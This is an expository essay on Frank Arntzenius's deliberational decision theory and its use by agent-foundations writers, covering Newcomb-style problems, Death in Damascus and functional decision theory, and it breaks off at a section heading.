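# How agent-foundations writers use Frank Arntzenius's deliberational decision theory

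## What Arntzenius proposed

Deliberational decision theory is a theory of rational choice for situations in which a person's leaning towards an act is evidence about what the act would bring about. Frank Arntzenius, a philosopher at Oxford, set it out in *No Regrets* (2007), printed in the 2008 volume of *Erkenntnis*. On this view, a rational person finishes deliberating with credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) that further deliberation would not change, including credences about what she will do. The theory is a form of causal decision theory and draws heavily on work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Writers in agent foundations, the abstract study of how an artificial agent ought to reason and choose, cite it mostly as a refined causal theory that their own rival theory, functional decision theory, should beat. On functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its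 decision procedure that would be best if everything running or predicting that procedure changed with it.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two theories that Arntzenius wanted to improve on give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. In Arntzenius's version, Mary can take box A alone or both boxes A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor expected her to take A alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Mary thinks the predictor is 90% reliable, and she cares only about the money.

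Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, given that one performs it. Given that Mary takes A alone, A is 90% likely to hold $10, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Given that she takes both boxes, A is 90% likely to be empty, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes A alone.

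Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that one expects to cause the best outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Arntzenius uses David Lewis's formulation. List the causal situations K that one might be in, each of which fixes how outcomes depend on acts. Work out the expected utility of an act within each situation, and average by one's current credence in each:

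CU(act) = Σ Cr(K) × EU_K(act)

This average is the act's causal utility. Mary has two causal situations, one in which box A is empty and one in which it contains $10, and nothing she does now can change which is actual. If her credence in the $10 is p, taking A alone is worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 1, so a causal decision theorist takes both whatever p is.

### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius sides with CDT here. His argument against EDT uses what he calls Desire Reflection, the principle that an option's desirability now should equal one's present expectation of its desirability later. He models it on Bas van Fraassen's principle about belief, and relies only on a weak version, which forbids mismatches that arise merely from learning something. He imagines a friend who shares your values and starting beliefs, has learned more than you, and may give you advice but not the information.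 Surely, he argues, you should take the advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

Now suppose Mary types her choice into a computer and sees what is in the boxes before anyone acts on that choice. She does not fully trust her memory of what she typed. If she sees that box A is empty, taking both boxes is worth 1 to her and taking A alone is worth 0. If she sees $10 in box A, taking both is worth 11 and taking A alone is worth 10. She will prefer to have taken both in either case, and she can work this out in advance. If she thinks there is an even chance that she typed "A alone", her expected later values are 5 for A alone and 6 for both, whereas the values she started from under EDT were 9 for A alone and 2 for both.

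The mismatch arises because EDT uses credences conditional on acts. A person who expects to update sensibly should expect her future unconditional credences to average out to her present ones, but her conditional credences need not. Causal utility uses unconditional credences in causal situations, so CDT satisfies the weak principle as long as one describes the situations finely enough.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post also titled *Desire Reflection*, doubted that the principle is a requirement of reason. In his counterexample, Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. She should obviously buy one. Later, she forgets whether she bought it and then learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she kept her dollar. The example counts against the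 principle as Arntzenius words it, but it is less damaging to what he needs from the principle, because winning is an effect of buying, whereas the predictor had filled box A before Mary typed anything. Arntzenius himself limits the principle to information one could have before acting when he defends CDT for an indeterministic world.

Arntzenius's new theory does not depend on his complaint against CDT. Benjamin Plommer (2015) points out in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that the complaint is a separate application of the idea of regret.

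### Psycho Johnny

The separate application starts from what Arntzenius calls Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song: a rational person should not be in a position to foresee regretting what she decides. He adapts an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny has a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing it is worth −100 to him if he is a psychopath, since he would die, and 10 if he is not. Not pushing is worth 0 either way. Johnny's credence that he is a psycho is only 0.01. But it is 0.9 conditional on his pushing, and 0 conditional on his not pushing. At the start,

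CU(push) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

so CDT favours pushing. Suppose Johnny decides to push, and is sure that he will. His credence in being a psycho rises to 0.9, and

CU(push) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −90 + 1 = −89

Arntzenius prints −80, an arithmetical slip that does not affect his point. Johnny now wishes he had decided otherwise. If he instead becomes sure that he will not push, he also becomes sure that he is not a psycho, and pushing is then worth 10. This is decision instability, in which becoming confident of any available act makes another act look better. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal utility on the supposition that one has decided on it, so neither of Johnny's acts is ratifiable.

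Arntzenius reports no strong intuition about whether Johnny should push, and he can imagine a causal decision theorist insisting that pushing is right. He objects to the foreseeable regret, which Desire Reflection does not rule out. Johnny's initial credences imply a credence of 1/90 in pushing, so his expected later value for pushing is 1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10 = 8.9. That is the value Desire Reflection requires, but Johnny still regrets whichever decision he makes.

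### The update rule and Johnny's equilibrium

Arntzenius's remedy is for Johnny to adjust his credences gradually. When pushing looks better, Johnny raises his credence that he will push somewhat, rather than becoming certain of it. He raises his credence that he is a psycho to match, recalculates the causal utilities, and adjusts again. He stops when his rule for adjusting credences would leave them unchanged. Such credences form a deliberational equilibrium.

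Arntzenius requires that the rule raise the credence only of acts whose causal utility exceeds the "status quo", and that it raise the combined credence of all such acts. He does not define the status quo. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, the philosopher James Joyce (2011) gives the formula from Skyrms's model, which is the average of the acts' causal utilities, weighted by one's current credence in performing each. In equilibrium, therefore, no act has a causal utility above this average, so all acts with positive credence have the same causal utility and no other act has more.

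One rule that Joyce describes multiplies the credence in each act by the ratio of its utility to that of the status quo, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0. Johnny's first round of deliberation would raise his credence in pushing from 0.0111 to about 0.0121 and lower the causal utility of pushing from 8.9 to 8.8, with many more small steps to follow. This rule also shows why Arntzenius needs his second condition. Multiplication leaves a credence of zero at zero, so if Johnny began certain that he would push, he would stay certain even if not pushing looked far better to him. Arntzenius's second condition requires him to move away from that certainty.

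Arntzenius also considers how a change in credence about acts should affect credence about everything else. He thinks it most natural to keep credences conditional on acts fixed, so that Johnny's 0.9 and 0 stay the same throughout, but he does not make this part of the theory. The choice of which credences to keep fixed can change the equilibrium. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, works through a similar case about a would-be assassin who may have a brain lesion. Keeping credences in the lesion given each act fixed yields an equilibrium credence of 0.6 in shooting, while keeping credences in each act given the lesion fixed yields 0.4. The credence in having the lesion is 0.5 either way.

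With the conditional credences fixed, pushing must be worth 0 to Johnny at equilibrium, because not pushing is always worth 0. If q is his credence in being a psycho, pushing is worth −100q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 110q, which is 0 when q = 1/11. Since q is 0.9 times his credence in pushing, his credence in pushing must be 10/99, or about 0.101.

In the article, Arntzenius instead gives credences of 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psycho. At those credences pushing is worth 10 − 9 = 1, which is better than both not pushing and the status quo. The printed credences are therefore not in equilibrium, and by Arntzenius's own rule Johnny should keep deliberating.

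| Johnny's state of mind | Credence in pushing | Credence in being a psycho | Causal utility of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/90 | 1/100 | 8.9 |
| Certain that he will push | 1 | 9/10 | −89 |
| Certain that he will not push | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| As printed | 10/110 | 9/110 | 1 |
| In equilibrium | 10/99 | 1/11 | 0 |

Since 10/110 is 1/11, the most likely explanation is that Arntzenius attached the right fraction to the wrong proposition and then multiplied by 0.9. No one seems to have pointed out the error. Plommer solves a variant with the same payoffs and gets a probability of 1/11 for being a psycho, but does not comment on the difference. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, reports Arntzenius's answer as 90% confidence in not pushing, which roughly fits both the printed figure and the correct one. Brad Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*,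 discusses the theory at some length without mentioning the numbers. The theory doesn't depend on these numbers, but anyone who tests the update rule against the printed example will find that the two don't match.

### Why an equilibrium exists, and which one to be in

Arntzenius argues that, given mild assumptions, everyone has an equilibrium, as Johnny does. If there are finitely many acts and situations, the possible credence distributions over them form a space that is finite-dimensional, convex (the line between any two points stays inside) and compact (closed and bounded). An update rule maps this space to itself. If the map is continuous, so that small changes in the input credences produce small changes in the output credences, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the map leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is an equilibrium.

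The theorem does not guarantee that a deliberator will reach an equilibrium. Armendt notes that with more than two options, whether a *stable* equilibrium exists under a given rule is a complicated question. Arntzenius largely sidesteps this by reasoning that an ideally rational person would never have had the wrong credences to begin with, so she is always in equilibrium. On his view, the step-by-step story is a "crutch" for seeing that equilibria exist.

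He then adds that when there are several equilibria, an ideally rational person is in one with the highest utility. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $2 in the left box if he expects you to choose left, and $1 in the right box if he expects you to choose right, leaving the other box empty. Being certain of going left is an equilibrium with utility 2. Being certain of going right is an equilibrium with utility 1, because you then expect the left box to be empty. A credence of 1/3 in going left is also an equilibrium, with utility 2/3. A deliberator who starts out nearly sure of going right will end up sure of it, though under Arntzenius's added condition she should have been sure of going left.

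That answer is sensible, but a causal decision theorist may not be able to justify it. Her confidence that she will go left is only evidence that the $2 is in the box, and doesn't cause it to be there. Arntzenius defends the rider only by saying that it would seem "a bit unfortunate" for someone ideally rational to end up in a worse equilibrium.

### Mixed decisions as credences

Johnny ends his deliberation with a credence of 10/99 in pushing. Game theorists would call this a mixed decision, an assignment of probabilities to several acts, and would usually think of it as a plan to randomize. Arntzenius rejects that reading for two reasons. People hardly ever have a chance device that could make the choice for them. And a person who did have one would face a different problem, with a separate act for each probability the device could be set to, and so uncountably many acts.

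Arntzenius's own view, which he calls tentative, is that a mixed decision is just the set of credences a rational person has about her own acts when she finishes deliberating. Decision theory then evaluates these credences and not the acts themselves, so if Johnny pushes, it does not evaluate his pushing. Arntzenius concedes that this is "odd, to say the least", and that he is not happy about resorting to mixed decisions. He accepts this because it removes decision instability and brings decision theory into line with game theory. If all players start from the same credences, treat one another's acts as uncorrelated and know one another's update rules, their deliberational equilibria are exactly the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of mixed decisions from which no player gains by deviating alone.

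That last result is Skyrms's. Arntzenius describes this part of his article as "little more than an exposition" of Skyrms's work, above all *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The model of deliberation as a sequence of small revisions and the requirement that each revision favour acts better than the status quo both come from that book. Arntzenius added the motivation from regret, the rider and the claim that a mixed decision is nothing more than a person's credences about what she will do. Skyrms, as Plommer reads him, keeps a nominal distinction between those credences and the person's state of indecision.

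Arif Ahmed has questioned the insistence on credences, asking how Johnny could be 90% confident of not pushing while perfectly indifferent between pushing and not pushing, and whether this would mean that he had given up his agency. Schwarz is not too worried, because a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can resolve on one and then be confident of eating it without liking it any better. It is less clear that this reply works for Johnny, because unlike the donkey, he would stop being indifferent as soon as he resolved on either option.

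### Plommer on the value of a mixed decision

Plommer's main objection concerns the status quo. Averaging the causal utilities of the acts gives the right value for a mixed decision only if the act that results is independent of the state of the world. This condition holds when the predictor foresees only the probabilities, but not when the predictor foresees the final act.

In one of Plommer's examples, a game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresaw the contestant would leave shut, and box A carries a $10 bonus. The equilibrium credence in opening A is 11/20, at which each box has a causal utility of 55, so averaging gives the mixed decision a value of 55 too. But the contestant is certain that the host foresaw which box she would open, however she came to open it, so she is certain to miss the $100. She can expect only the $10 bonus with probability 11/20, which is worth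 5.5. After making the mixed decision, she would therefore prefer either pure one. The same calculation for Johnny's mixed decision gives 10/99 × (−89), or about −9, compared with 0 for either pushing or not pushing.

If an agent can choose a mixed decision, this objection succeeds, and the proposed equilibrium is no more ratifiable than the pure acts were. On Arntzenius's official reading, however, Johnny's credences are not a third option, and the average serves only as a benchmark for his update rule. No other benchmark would work. If the status quo were worth −9, both of Johnny's acts would exceed it, and the rule would require him to raise both credences, which is impossible because they already sum to 1. Plommer accepts that the credences survive the objection, and even that a rational agent should end up with them, though for a reason closer to Joyce's rival account, on which they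 follow from considering all the available evidence.

Arntzenius's theory does not deliver the freedom from regret that his title promises. Johnny can foresee that if he finds himself pushing the button, he will become 90% confident that he is a psycho and will wish he had not pushed it. Plommer also raises this worry but does not pursue it. Arntzenius could answer that Johnny never decided to push, and so has no decision to regret. That answer is literally consistent with Piaf's maxim, but it is hard to see why it should comfort Johnny.

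### An agent punished for being unsure

The official reading faces a difficulty that does not depend on how one values mixed decisions. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz borrows a story in which a man must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one he predicted the man would choose. Death's predictions are right 60% of the time. Schwarz gives Death a sister, who kills the man at once if he ends his deliberation unsure of what he will do. Deliberational decision theory leads him to even credences, so the sister kills him. If he settled on either city, he would have a 40% chance of living. Neither choice is ratifiable, but Schwarz suggests that he should surely make one.

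Arntzenius could reply by pointing to a footnote in which he allows for predictors who respond to a person's final credences, provided that the response varies continuously with them. A predictor who pays out only if the person's credences are all short of certainty would break his existence proof, but he dismisses such predictors as physically impossible, on the grounds that the laws of our world are very plausibly continuous. The sister, who spares people who are certain and kills everyone else, is a predictor of this kind.

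So the footnote resolves the case as Schwarz states it, but a small change brings the problem back. Suppose the sister's chance of striking rises smoothly from zero, when the man is certain of either city, to 99%, when his credences are even. Arntzenius permits this, and Brouwer's theorem applies, so an equilibrium exists. Certainty is still not an equilibrium, because a man sure of one city thinks the other is the better bet. Even credences are the only equilibrium, and they leave him less than a 1% chance of living. The problem therefore arises even when an equilibrium exists, because being in equilibrium can itself cause his death.

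A reader commenting on Schwarz's post warned against treating indecision as another option, since the theory would then both require the man to be undecided and forbid it. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not an option, but held that any theory that offers it as the *solution* to a problem must account for cases where it is punished. Arntzenius's best answer is probably the one he gives to the charge that causal decision theorists end up poorer, which is that a predictor can reward irrationality without making it rational. Likewise, a reward for holding a belief is not evidence for that belief. But this answer requires a defense of equilibrium based on which beliefs the evidence supports, and the argument Arntzenius actually gives is about regret.

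## Levinstein and Soares on Death in Damascus

Joyce, unlike Arntzenius, defends equilibrium by appeal to evidence. Soares and Levinstein (2017) develop Joyce's version of causal decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and then try to refute it. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Benjamin Levinstein is a philosopher. Their paper introduced functional decision theory (FDT), and *The Journal of Philosophy* later published a revised version under the same title (Levinstein and Soares 2020). They wanted cases with clearer answers than Newcomb's problem, because they think intuitions about that problem are too divided to settle anything.

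### The problem and its equilibrium

You are in Damascus, and Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000, and you will die if you and Death are in the same city. Death is a perfect predictor. He predicted yesterday where you would be, and he must stick to that prediction. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the story into decision theory in 1978. The $1 fare makes this version asymmetric.

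Suppose your credence that you will stay is 0.9. Your credence that Death will be in Damascus is then also 0.9, and

CU(stay) = 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

CU(flee) = 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = 899

On Joyce's account, it is premature to conclude that CDT tells you to flee, because the calculation is itself evidence. If you regard yourself as rational and see that fleeing looks better, you should become more confident that you will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. So you condition your credences on the result and recalculate until you reach equilibrium. If p is your credence in staying, staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 1,000p − 1. These are equal when p = 0.5005, which leaves a credence of 0.4995 in fleeing.

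Each act then has a causal utility of 499.5, although you are certain to die. The two are consistent because causal utility measures how you would fare in each city with Death's location held fixed, and you think he is about equally likely to be in either. But the figure is a poor guide to what you can expect to receive. An agent who relied on it would even pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if she survives. The online article *Death in Damascus* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, raised this objection with Joyce in conversation.

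### What Joyce and Arntzenius say about acting

Soares and Levinstein attribute the most recent solutions to Arntzenius and Joyce, note that both rely mainly on Skyrms's model of deliberation, and say that the differences between them "won't matter much for us". Arntzenius and Joyce agree on the equilibrium credences but disagree about why a rational person should have them and what follows for her acts.

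Joyce's reason is a requirement, which Armendt calls Full Information, that you take account of all freely available relevant evidence before deciding. In an unstable problem, each evaluation gives you more such evidence, so you are in a position to evaluate your options only at equilibrium. At equilibrium, staying and fleeing are tied for best, and Joyce permits either. Arntzenius argues from regret. Soares and Levinstein correctly report that his theory does not specify which acts are rational, but they leave out that he calls this view tentative.

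Armendt himself blurs the difference. He says Arntzenius advises breaking the tie by performing the appropriate mixed act, and he thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could both endorse the rule "just pick". In Arntzenius's article, credences stop changing when causal utilities are equal. Arntzenius never treats that equality as permission to pick, and his mixed decisions are credences, not acts to perform.

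The difference matters because Soares and Levinstein go on to object to an act. They say that a follower of CDT will sometimes pay $1 to flee to a city where she is sure to die. Joyce has to defend that payment as permissible. Arntzenius has said nothing in its favour, so the objection applies to him only with a further premise.

### The pseudorandom coin

Levinstein and Soares add the premise that the agent flips a coin whose bias matches her credences, and stays with probability 0.5005. The coin is pseudorandom, so she can't predict how it will land but Death can. In 2017 they gave two reasons for this assumption.

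One reason is that both Joyce and Arntzenius supposedly accept deciding by such a coin as "at least rationally permissible". This is true of Joyce, who permits deciding by a coin of any bias, but Arntzenius does not say it. To call an act permissible is to evaluate it, and a theory that does not evaluate acts does not thereby permit them all.

Arntzenius himself objected that adding a chance device also creates a different decision problem, and the pseudorandom coin does badly in that problem. Suppose you are sure you will flip it. Death knows how it will land, so you are sure the coin will send you to him. Flipping is then worth 0 if you stay and −1 if you flee, or about −0.5 on average. With Death's location held fixed, going directly to either city is worth 499.5. You would therefore wish you had not decided to flip, so flipping is not ratifiable. It looks as good as the other options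 only if one treats the coin as independent of Death's location, which is the mistake Plommer found in the usual valuation of mixed decisions.

The better reason is that rational credences should be well calibrated. If a person faces many such problems and always expects to stay with probability 0.5005, she should stay about that often. This doesn't show that she flips anything, since any way of breaking ties with the right long-run frequency would do, but the complaint depends only on the frequency. Calibration also counts against Joyce's permissiveness, because a person who always stays when her options are tied, and knows this about herself, cannot keep a credence of 0.5005 in staying.

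So a weaker form of the complaint applies to Arntzenius's theory. The theory never implies that paying is rational, but the ideally rational people he describes, if well calibrated, pay for a pointless journey about half the time.

Levinstein and Soares seem to have noticed that the first reason was inadequate. An anonymised manuscript of the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* drops both reasons and the claim about what Arntzenius permits. In it they call his silence about acts "unattractive", since they want decision theory to guide action, and then add predictable mental coins of every bias to the agent's options "for the sake of generality". The criticism of his silence is reasonable, and Arntzenius comes close to making it himself. Adding the coins is more doubtful, because it changes the problem in just the way he warned about. Armendt similarly warns against "solving" a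 decision problem by adding options. The manuscript is not identical to the printed article. Its abstract calls the counterexamples to EDT and CDT "fatal", as the 2017 abstract did, but the printed abstract omits the word.

With these payoffs, there is a limit to how much the agent can lose on average by fleeing, although MIRI's *New paper*, announcing the 2017 paper, claimed that a CDT agent "will happily give up arbitrary amounts of utility". If the fare is c dollars, her equilibrium credence in fleeing is (1,000 − c)/2,000, which falls to zero when the fare reaches $1,000, the value of her life. Her average loss is greatest at a fare of $500, when she flees a quarter of the time and loses $125 on average.

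### Ahmed's random coin

Arif Ahmed's objection, published in 2014, does not depend on any assumption about tie-breaking. In the version that Soares and Levinstein use, travel to Aleppo is free, and someone offers to sell you a truly indeterministic coin for $1. If you buy it, the coin decides where you go. Death can predict whether you will buy it, but he can do no better than chance at predicting how it will land, so buying gives you a 50% chance of survival. If you don't buy it, he predicts your location perfectly and you are certain to die.

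CDT nevertheless ranks buying below some other option. Wherever Death is, the coin has a 50% chance of taking you to the other city, so buying is worth 500 − 1 = 499. If d is your credence that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 1,000d. These values add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more whatever d is.

No deliberational equilibrium gives any credence to buying the coin, because in equilibrium every act with positive credence has the highest causal utility available, and buying never does. The only equilibrium is a credence of 1/2 in each city and zero in the coin. On Arntzenius's theory, a rational person finishes deliberating certain that she will not buy the coin, and so certain that she will die. Arntzenius doesn't say which act she should perform, but this does little to defend his theory, because it still requires her to rule out the one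 act that could save her. Soares and Levinstein rightly say in a footnote that the case counts against both Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT.

The problem would remain if the coin were free instead of costing $1. Buying would then be worth 500, and any credence in buying, from zero to one, would be part of an equilibrium if the rest were divided equally between the cities. All these equilibria would have a causal utility of 500, so Arntzenius's rider, which selects the equilibrium with the highest utility, would give no reason to prefer an even chance of living to certain death.

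The result is especially awkward for a theory motivated by regret. Suppose Death is equally likely to be in either city if he foresees that you will buy the coin. If you decide to buy it, you will regret spending the $1, since going straight to either city will then look just as safe. If you decide to stay or to flee, you will think that the other city would have saved your life. You can foresee some regret whichever option you choose, but buying the coin leads to $1 of regret and the other options lead to $1,000. Piaf's maxim allows no regret at all, and Arntzenius satisfies it by evaluating credences instead of acts. He would have recommended buying the coin if he had aimed to minimize regret instead.

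### Replies on behalf of CDT

Schwarz replied to Ahmed in *Dicing with death*, a blog post that shares its title with Ahmed's article. A person who ends deliberation undecided must still end up somewhere, so something in her has to break the tie. Schwarz asks whether Death can foresee the result of that process as well as the result of the coin toss. With survival worth 10, death worth 0 and a fee of d for the coin, the average payoffs at first appear to be these:

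| What Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither result | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin toss only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both results | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of the four cases. EDT does better in one, in which Death can foresee only the tie-break, but that is the case Ahmed describes and Soares and Levinstein stipulate.

Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision in this case. Someone undecided between the cities can be sure that Death will find her, so her indecision is worse than any of her options, and she has reason to leave it. Buying the coin is not stable either, so no choice or state of indecision is an equilibrium. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among states that are not in equilibrium. The decision to use the coin is the best of those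 states by the measure he proposes.

Using that defense means conceding most of what the critics wanted, and Arntzenius can't adopt it. His update rule compares each act's causal utility with the average for the acts, so equal credences in the acts are in equilibrium, however bad it is to be in that state.

Schwarz also tries to weaken the intuition in favour of the coin. Suppose you must give up your arms to get it. If you are confident that you will take the coin, Death's location no longer depends on a prediction of which city you will end up in, so going straight to Aleppo gives you a fair chance of surviving with your arms. This shows that taking the coin is unstable, but Death will have predicted the choice of anyone who acts on this reasoning, and that person will die in Aleppo. Schwarz accepts that going straight to either city would be even worse than taking the coin.

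Armendt defends a general account of unstable problems, though he does not discuss the coin. He argues that CDT endorses whatever has the highest causal utility by your *current* credences. If its advice changes during deliberation, that is because your evidence has changed, and the advice is correct each time. This is a good answer to the charge that CDT is committed to its first recommendation in Death in Damascus. It does not help with the random coin, because buying it falls short of the best option by at least $1 at every stage of deliberation, so on Armendt's account a causal decision theorist has to accept that refusing the coin is right.

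*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018), an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, defends something close to that. Yucheng Lu argues that Death's powers are hard to reconcile with a working chance device, and that the story is incomplete until someone explains how he predicts so well. Lu thinks that, given an explanation, it is no longer clear that buying the coin is the right choice, and a causal decision theorist may legitimately accept the unpopular verdict. The demand for an explanation is fair, since whatever breaks a tie in a person's head could be as unpredictable as a coin. But if it is, Death can't foresee the tie-break, and this is a different case, one that according to Schwarz was never a problem for CDT. If Death can foresee it, the reason for buying the coin remains.

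### Functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein conclude that CDT leaves out a way in which the world depends on what you decide. Their formulas for CDT and FDT differ only in what the agent imagines changing. The notation P(s | do(X = x)) stands for the probability of s if one sets X to x, carries the change through to everything that depends on X, and leaves the rest alone. In this notation,

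U_CDT(a) = Σ P(s | do(act = a)) × u(a, s)

U_FDT(a) = Σ P(s | do(output of the decision algorithm = a)) × u(a, s)

where u(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. Death's location does not depend causally on your act, so the first formula leaves him where he is. It does depend on the output of the algorithm by which you decide, since his prediction reflects that output. If you imagine the output being "flee", you and Death are both in Aleppo and you get −1. If you imagine it being "stay", you are both in Damascus and you get 0, so an FDT agent stays. She also buys the random coin, since 499 is better than 0. She needs no equilibrium, because the value of each option no longer depends on how confident she is that she will choose it.

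The 2017 text usually describes Death as running a copy of your algorithm. The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* relaxes this to allow an appointment book whose entries reliably depend on how you decide, but not one whose entries merely correlate with your decision. If a predictor in Newcomb's problem judged people only by eye colour, an FDT agent would take both boxes, though she takes one box in the standard version.

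This is also how FDT differs from EDT. In Levinstein and Soares's XOR Blackmail case, your house may have termites that would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether it does sends you a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you will not. Given the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because she reasons that her decision affects whether she gets such letters but not whether she has termites.

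FDT has a serious gap, which Levinstein and Soares acknowledge. An algorithm has only one possible output on a given input, so asking what would happen if it gave a different one means reasoning from a logical impossibility. MIRI compares this to asking how the world would look if the largest number in the set {1, 2, 3} were different. No one had a full theory of such reasoning, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as linked. Levinstein and Soares hold that the right answers are clear in the cases they discuss. This is plausible for Death in Damascus but less so for some of the cases below.

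### Death on Olympus

Soares and Levinstein allow that another version of CDT might recommend buying the random coin. Buying it is better than staying if Death is in Damascus and better than fleeing if he is in Aleppo, so neither act beats it in every situation. The Death on Olympus case is meant to remove this possibility. In it, going to Aleppo is free, and you can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If you die there, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you, or $500 after the cost of the climb. If you survive there, you gain $1,000 and are $1 worse off overall.

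| Your choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, either city is better for you than Olympus. Climbing is therefore strictly dominated, and no set of credences about Death's location gives it the highest causal utility. This holds whether one follows Joyce, Arntzenius or neither. The only exception Levinstein and Soares know of is a nonstandard theory by Wolfgang Spohn, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities, dies and gets 0. An FDT agent expects to meet Death wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets 500.

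The Olympus case covers more theories than the random coin does, but it is less likely to persuade their defenders. Like going to Olympus, taking one box in Newcomb's problem is strictly dominated but makes people richer. Arntzenius already accepts that rational people can foreseeably end up poorer than irrational ones, and he could say the same about Olympus. But he could not say that the rational choice is stable, as taking both boxes is. Someone sure of going to Damascus wishes she were going to Aleppo, and vice versa, so the causal theorist rejects the profitable option without having a settled alternative.

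### Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

Soares and Levinstein are more generous to CDT on Psychopath Button, the case from Egan that Arntzenius adapted for Johnny. They give no exact payoffs, but concede that under Joyce's solution CDT "seems to get this case close to right". A CDT agent ends up highly confident that he will not press the button, though he may still toss a heavily biased coin that leaves a small probability of pressing it. An FDT agent never presses it. This assumes the reading they find most natural, on which being a psychopath is a matter of how one would decide in various circumstances, so deciding to press would *make* the agent a psychopath. They note that if psychopathy is instead a fixed condition that partly controls what people do, FDT's answer is less obvious.

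They apply that second treatment to Murder Lesion, a case they take from Joyce. Shooting a despot is worth 10 if you hit him and −30 if you miss, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people miss. Shooting is the choice of 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of those without it. In equilibrium your credence that you have the lesion is 0.25, because shooting is then also worth 0. They infer that CDT agents shoot with 25% probability however strong the correlation is, but this confuses credence in the lesion with credence in the act. If the credences in the lesion given each act are held fixed, as Arntzenius thinks most natural, the equilibrium credence in shooting is 9/28, or about 0.32. The two credences would be equal if the correlation were perfect, but in general they differ. The complaint still holds with the corrected figure, since agents who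 shoot at that rate do worse on average than agents who never shoot.

It is less clear that FDT does better. Levinstein and Soares find the case underspecified for FDT, and in the version they work out, the lesion sometimes forces people to shoot or to abstain regardless of what FDT recommends. When its recommendation does have an effect, FDT recommends shooting. They accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average than those who don't, but attribute this to "factors outside of fdt's control". Causal decision theorists say much the same about people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The two sides disagree about which factors an agent's decision controls, and comparing average payoffs cannot settle that.

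## Four citations in the functional decision theory paper

Soares also wrote a longer defence of FDT with Yudkowsky, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They judge a decision theory by how much its followers gain on average. They compare Carl, who follows CDT, with Fiona, who follows FDT, and cite Arntzenius's article to support four claims about CDT and EDT.

### Advice to abandon CDT

Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. They argue that CDT does not, because it advises an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in Newcomb-like problems that have already begun. They cite Arntzenius and an earlier MIRI paper for this.

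Arntzenius's article does not discuss agents who change their own decision procedures. The nearest topic is Desire Reflection, but that principle is not an objection to a follower of CDT who commits in advance to taking one box. Her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box, whereas taking one box later would not, so she is valuing two different acts.

The MIRI paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), does contain the argument. It describes an agent that is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Before the copying, CDT advises the agent to reprogram itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. After the copying, CDT advises against the same change, because the copy's choice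 is now causally independent of the agent's and defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does.

This leaves the agent open to exploitation by anyone who obtained its original program. In another of their cases, a researcher with that program can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he predicts from the program that the agent will pay. The agent cannot now causally affect how its original program behaves when he studies it, so CDT gives it no reason to change itself, and it pays.

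Soares and Fallenstein cite Arntzenius's article only for other points, such as CDT's standing among academics. They also cite an earlier paper he co-wrote with Elga and Hawthorne. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) is about puzzles that arise when decisions involve infinities, not Newcomb-like problems, so it is not a better source, even though its title mentions binding. The citation should have been to Soares and Fallenstein alone. This correction does not weaken the argument, though some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational advice can change over time in this way.

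### A true announcement that costs money

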